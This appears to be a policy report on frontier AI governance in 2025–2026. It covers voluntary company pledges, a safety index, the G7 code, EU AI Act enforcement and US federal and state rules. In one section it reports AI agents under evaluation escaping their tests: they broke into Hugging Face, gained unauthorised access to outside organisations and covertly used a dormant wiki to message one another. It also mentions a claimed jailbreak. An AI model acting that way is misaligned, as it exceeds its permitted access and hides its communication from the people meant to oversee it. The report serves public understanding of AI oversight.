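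Establishing whether a company has kept its word is harder still. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it usually publishes safety information. A policy expert pointed Fortune to Google's earlier promises to the Biden administration and under a G7 code to produce such reports. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. By then Google had published the card. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK's testing institute, among others, had tested the model.

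Google could defend itself on the wording of its promise to report publicly on its models, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for those reports. The lawmakers had the better argument about the promise's purpose, since people who start using a model before its safety report appears cannot take the report into account. No official was responsible for settling the dispute.

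### Grading the companies

Outside groups have partly filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0. The table compares the results with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous winter.

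| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The companies' ranking is more informative than small changes in their scores. OpenAI lost a grade because its score fell by 0.03, which one reviewer could have caused. The institute had also added indicators on military use and major incidents. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so the drop in its score may partly reflect missing information.

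The index has the same basic weakness as the White House study, because the institute relies mostly on company disclosures that it cannot verify. The index also reflects the institute's own view of what companies should do. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that statement has reason to give the information-sharing grade less weight.

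The survey revealed facts that companies had not advertised, including that OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would work towards sharing information about dangers with governments. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for information sharing, partly because it had an agreement with the US testing institute. Both findings can be true, because a company can give officials access to its models without committing to notify them when something goes wrong.

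The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. These changes are hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, but a company that publishes and explains its new policy, as Anthropic did, can argue that it followed the Seoul procedure for changing its approach.

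### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, tried to get companies to report regularly. During Japan's presidency in 2023, it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions on matters such as risk management and incident reporting. Companies signed the White House and Seoul promises but not this code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in 2024 to find a way to monitor the code's use.

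The result was a voluntary questionnaire, launched in February 2025, with the answers published in full. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes it as a monitoring mechanism that the OECD helped to develop, "informed by leading AI developers", so the companies being monitored helped to choose the questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process* gave the same total on 4 May 2026.

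On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, which covers AI agents and has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the launch list, though they may still report. The new version will probably bring in many more reports, but most will have little bearing on frontier models. The OECD does not grade the answers or penalise poor ones, so the main benefit is that outsiders can compare companies' answers to the same questions.

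### What governments added

Few companies had a safety framework before the Seoul deadline, although governments did not invent the idea. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A copy of METR's list from before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 names twelve companies, and no others had published one by that December. Most of the growth therefore came around the Seoul deadline and stopped soon after it. If companies had mainly been preparing for European and American laws, more would probably have published later in 2025, as those laws came closer. The timing suggests that the summit persuaded several companies to write a framework they would otherwise have delayed or never written.

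The effect of the White House promises is harder to identify. The Frontier Model Forum began in the same month and gave its members the kind of information-sharing body they had just promised to create or join, but its founders may have planned it before they made the promises.

In both cases governments obtained a public text naming the companies, which lawmakers, journalists and watchdogs could later use against them, but no agreed tests, common thresholds or anyone to judge a breach. Governments could have avoided some of these gaps without a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a public report, for example after six months. The White House had adopted some of these ideas by 2024, when it secured promises on sexual images made without consent and gave Meta and Microsoft different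 tasks to suit their platforms.

The frameworks now have more legal weight than the promises that led to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but the developers still define the thresholds.

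## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union gave company safety frameworks a role in binding law shortly before California did. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives developers of the most capable models a short list of legal duties. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that outside experts then wrote with input from companies, campaigners and governments.

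### Four duties and a code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the line. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

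1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may stem from its development, sale or use;
3. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties do not specify a particular test, a capability threshold or an acceptable level of risk. Until a formal European standard exists, a provider can rely on the code to show that it complies. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate method of doing so.

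Article 56 of the EU AI Act also gave companies a reason to help with the code. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose its own common rules.

The code's safety chapter works much like the company policies that preceded it. Each signatory writes a safety framework and applies it to its models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider identifies a model's systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process until they are acceptable. The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

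The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, but the public may see neither. The code requires a signatory to publish summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act protects trade secrets in what companies submit. A company can therefore comply with European law without publishing its framework, although publication was the central promise in Seoul.

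### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They led four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on assessing systemic risks, one on reducing those risks by technical means, and one on managing them inside companies. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures.

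An opening consultation drew about 430 written submissions, and nearly a thousand people registered for the first meeting in September 2024. Drafts followed in November, December and March, each with a round of comments. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* reported that they had by then heard from 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, campaign groups and representatives of member states. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August.

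The European Commission (2025) describes the code of practice as three separately authored chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The list of risks that every provider must assess changed more than most of the code. The first draft had six: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were still compulsory. Automated AI research had become one of the capabilities that might create a risk. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a second list, which providers could consider when deciding what else to assess.

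Rights groups argued that developers would have little reason to look for risks on an optional list. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process that month because it saw no real protection for access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that it was undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code.

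Google and Meta, by contrast, said in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act. Google objected in particular to the rules on copyright and outside testing. A longer compulsory list would also have required more evaluations of every new model, in areas where good tests may not exist.

Both sides could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination does not fit this part of the definition well, because a simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate too. But the definition also names negative effects on fundamental rights, alongside public health, safety and security, so a provider that never considered those effects would be ignoring part of it. The definition therefore supports leaving discrimination off a list of risks that every model is assumed to pose, but gives much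 less support to making it optional to consider effects on fundamental rights.

The final text came close to this position. CSET reports that providers must always assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must now also look for other large-scale threats to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider decides whether it has found one. A provider could look into discrimination, conclude that the risk is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities and stop there. The AI Office could dispute that conclusion, but it would have to make the case itself.

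Supporters of the shorter list can point out that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination, such as when employers use AI to choose staff. But that protection is arriving late, since certain organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured large technology companies. Together with the German group LobbyControl, it found that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to large online meetings, where they could vote for the questions they wanted answered.

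Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite all model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while campaign groups, academics and others "may support the process". This difference has a practical reason, since providers know which tests they can run and would have to carry out the commitments. But they also had the most to gain from weaker commitments, and separate meetings made it harder for others to answer their arguments.

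It is harder to establish whether the companies' access changed the code, because the published drafts show what changed between versions but not whose arguments persuaded the chairs. The move to four risks suited the companies, but it also suited experts who wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic harm. The companies did not get everything they asked for, since the final code kept independent evaluation, which Google had opposed.

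### The companies that signed and those that refused

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

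xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the main obstacle for every critic. Frontier developers already had frameworks with capability thresholds, so much of the chapter asked them to do what they had promised elsewhere. The copyright chapter affected how they obtained training data, on which they had made fewer promises.

The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Meta, which did not sign, got no such assurance but had the same legal duties. All developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

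### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to take specific measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

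The Commission used these powers for the first time in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Many concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. She wanted to know how the developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release.

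A company has to answer a formal request from the Commission. If it does not, the Commission can issue a second request and then fine the company for failing to respond. No official had comparable power over the companies that signed the White House or Seoul promises.

The AI Office has limited means to check the answers. Pisonero Hernández, of the news service Agence Europe, reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, but *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives 2027 as the target for having this in operation.

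### Agents that left their tests

The Commission's first difficult case began just before its powers took effect. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that the UN's scientific panel later examined. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

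Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own, but DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller European technology companies, pointed out that almost everything publicly known about the incident came from OpenAI.

A third case became public in September. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay, as the Act requires.

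In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

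The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither a formal investigation nor a finding that either company had broken the law.

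### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Legislators wanted companies and scientists to be able to experiment without first meeting every duty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two companies' cases as the first test of how far the exemption goes.

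Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought it a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it had escaped from a test. The Act's definitions support his argument by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased model may therefore not count as a general-purpose model.

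An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but thought the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. A regulator would understandably want this power in such a case, but the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, not on where the damage occurs.

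The Commission has better arguments in the rest of the text. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would have little effect if the Act never covered development. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission had already said in a question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to the development stage, including documenting tests and reducing the sources of systemic risk. But these duties could still apply only to models that a company eventually releases, and the provider would then answer for how it developed them after release.

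The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. This limit is a poor match for the summer's incidents, because it concerns planned trials of a system outside the laboratory and neither company meant its agents to reach other organisations.

The strength of the Commission's case against OpenAI may depend largely on which model did what. DIGITAL SME notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI had duties to assess and reduce that model's risks and could not easily claim it was still awaiting release. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. The Commission's case is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the internal model.

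The exemption may not cover a company that uses an unreleased model for its everyday work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads it as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore apply to some internal agents, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were under evaluation, which is much closer to what the exemption protects.

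If the courts accept the narrow reading, developers could run their most dangerous experiments outside the Act's scope until release. Under the broad reading, companies might disclose fewer failed tests, because each disclosure could lead to a fine. A duty to report every escape, with lighter penalties for prompt and full reports, would address both problems but would probably require a change in the law.

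### The case for state authority

The people who would suffer from a catastrophic AI failure did not choose AI companies' executives and cannot remove them. They can, however, vote for the legislators who write a law, and courts can review how officials apply it. Governments also have a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable because they must weigh safety against other public interests, while a company that judges its own model has revenue at stake.

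A law can also apply to the careless rivals that Anthropic blamed when it gave up its general promise to pause. A company that ignores the law can lose money or access to a market.

The European record only partly supports the argument from legitimacy. Elected legislators decided that providers must deal with systemic risk, but they never voted on the four risks every provider must assess. Experts appointed by officials chose those risks, after meetings in which companies had better access than campaigners. Some legislators thought the third draft departed from what they had agreed. They could appeal to a published law, and the final text restored some of what that draft had weakened. Nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable basis for objecting when the company dropped cyber operations from its own policy.

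The Act treats companies more equally than the voluntary promises do. Meta refused the code but is still bound by the duties, and Chinese companies that made no promise in Washington have received questions they are legally required to answer. The Act applies only in the EU market, however, so a developer that sells nothing there can still set a reckless pace. Scrutiny also depends on what officials know. OpenAI and Anthropic were questioned partly because they had disclosed their incidents, and members of the Commission's expert panel worried that many others went unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. A company that looks less carefully for such incidents, or keeps quiet about them, may face fewer questions.

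The Commission has used the threat of a fine to obtain answers, but it has not yet fined a developer for a safety failure or ordered one to withdraw a frontier model. Four months is too short to call this a failure, especially while the law's reach is in dispute. The lack of independent evidence is a more lasting weakness. In November 2026, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

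## Federal access and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The federal government wants early access to the most capable models and some control over who uses them, mainly because of the damage these models could do in cyberattacks, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish safety policies and follow them.

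### From the 2023 order to Executive Order 14409

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make frontier developers report to the government (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). A company training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to give the Commerce Department information about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The order did not let officials block a release. President Trump, who had campaigned against the order as a barrier to innovation, revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

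Federal interest in frontier safety revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could fix their own software. Roll Call (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered mandatory reviews of such models and then dropped the idea. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with each model before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying cut this to 30 days.

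Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, the process has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, lead this work.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
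3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Steps three and four are voluntary. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured that clause because he believed licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

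The federal agenda is therefore much narrower than Europe's. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not be covered. A public benchmark could help attackers, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The order leaves the standards agency NIST, which houses the federal testing centre CAISI, with only a consultative role.

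The details are in a framework that the White House finalised in August 2026. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September that the administration had not published it, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unpublished in mid-October. Companies had more influence over the text than the public did. Axios reported that they sent back edits to a draft, but that officials did not let them copy or photograph the final version when they saw it at a meeting. One person familiar with the process said the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they made it.

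People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a large gap in a scheme for early review, because a developer who finds a problem after release can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. During the review, officials must keep models in high-security environments and log who uses them.

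### The hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would now need a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

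Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The two products shared an underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and a smaller group received Mythos, which had some safeguards removed.

The government gave its reasons mostly in private. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos (bypass its safeguards). The administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

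Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company understood the concern to be about Fable and said it had received only verbal evidence. The supposed jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, the company's cooperation with some officials did not protect it from an order by others.

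In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge which account is right.

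### Was it legal?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately. Kessler said such a notice does not need formal approval from the other departments that review export licences.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal provisions. The first, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, was a poor fit because Lutnick restricted foreigners from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The second, a statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

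Even if the government could control the models, it is doubtful that using one counts as exporting it. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

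The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. However, the same rules exclude "object code", the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code an export of this kind, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. Lawfare was more favourable, finding the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

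Lutnick eased the hold on 26 June by allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to his letter, quoted in Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if it failed to do so, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

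The federal government had no AI safety statute, but it took one of the world's most capable models off the market in a few hours because an old power, export controls, happened to be available. That power also determined the remedy. Export controls apply only to foreigners, but if a jailbreak made Fable dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one.

### How voluntary is federal access now?

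OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

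The Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, said the hold was the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

"Licensing" is a slight exaggeration, because no rule requires a developer to wait for approval and many companies with weaker models will probably never take part. For the leading developers, however, the practical difference is small, because any company that receives a request knows how two earlier ones turned out. Anthropic refused a request to pause and lost both products for more than two weeks. OpenAI accepted a similar request and launched within days.

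The same think tank accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. It worries mainly that, without published rules, a president could favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones. The government was already in a legal battle with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen contract terms barring domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI suggests that the government had wider concerns about cyberattacks, but officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the dispute.

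Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Kessler, by contrast, told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### From a veto in California to laws in three states

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given public officials a say over the release of dangerous models. It required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

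Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but Newsom could have asked for a better one and kept the limit on releases. His stated reason therefore does not rule out the possibility that lobbying also mattered.

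Newsom then turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended whistleblower protections, incident reporting, third-party assessments and more public information about safety practices. It advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies to regulate.

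Wiener drew on the experts' report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. New York followed with its RAISE Act. The table compares these two laws with the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
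| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above the same computing line; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A safety protocol and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and model reports, much as in California |
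| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of several things, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Legislators named these risks but left developers to choose the tests and thresholds. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework.

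A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid a penalty by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that most of the duties cover. The definitions also leave gaps. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

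New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the state's act in June 2025. That version prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but New York added an oversight office within its financial regulator, where large developers must register.

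Both states therefore dropped a public rule against dangerous releases shortly before the federal government stopped one without any such rule.

### How audits disappeared and came back

Under industry pressure, legislators delayed and then dropped a requirement for independent audits. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026. The July 2025 text of SB 53 had a similar requirement, postponed until 2030, but legislators deleted it in September, shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had argued that compulsory audits were too burdensome. Anthropic endorsed the bill after the deletion.

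Lobbying probably explains the deletion but, as with the EU's code, the drafts alone cannot prove it. There is better evidence that lobbying influenced an earlier change to SB 1047. Anthropic had asked in a public letter for less enforcement before any harm occurred. Legislators then limited the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Illinois brought back an audit requirement in SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. The law requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, but is otherwise similar to the laws in California and New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

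OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*). Their support is understandable, since an audit does not by itself limit what a company may release. Anthropic also already submits parts of its safety reports to outside review, so it loses little if its rivals must do something similar.

Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to go further and require a federal licence for every frontier model, based on an audit by an approved independent organisation. To prevent long delays, the government would have a fixed time to object, after which the model would count as approved.

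### Federal attempts to override the states

Many AI companies and Republican politicians want one national rule in place of the state laws. They argue that 50 different laws would be expensive, especially for small firms, and would slow the country in its competition with China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that the ban would remove existing protections while Congress offered nothing to replace them. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

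Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

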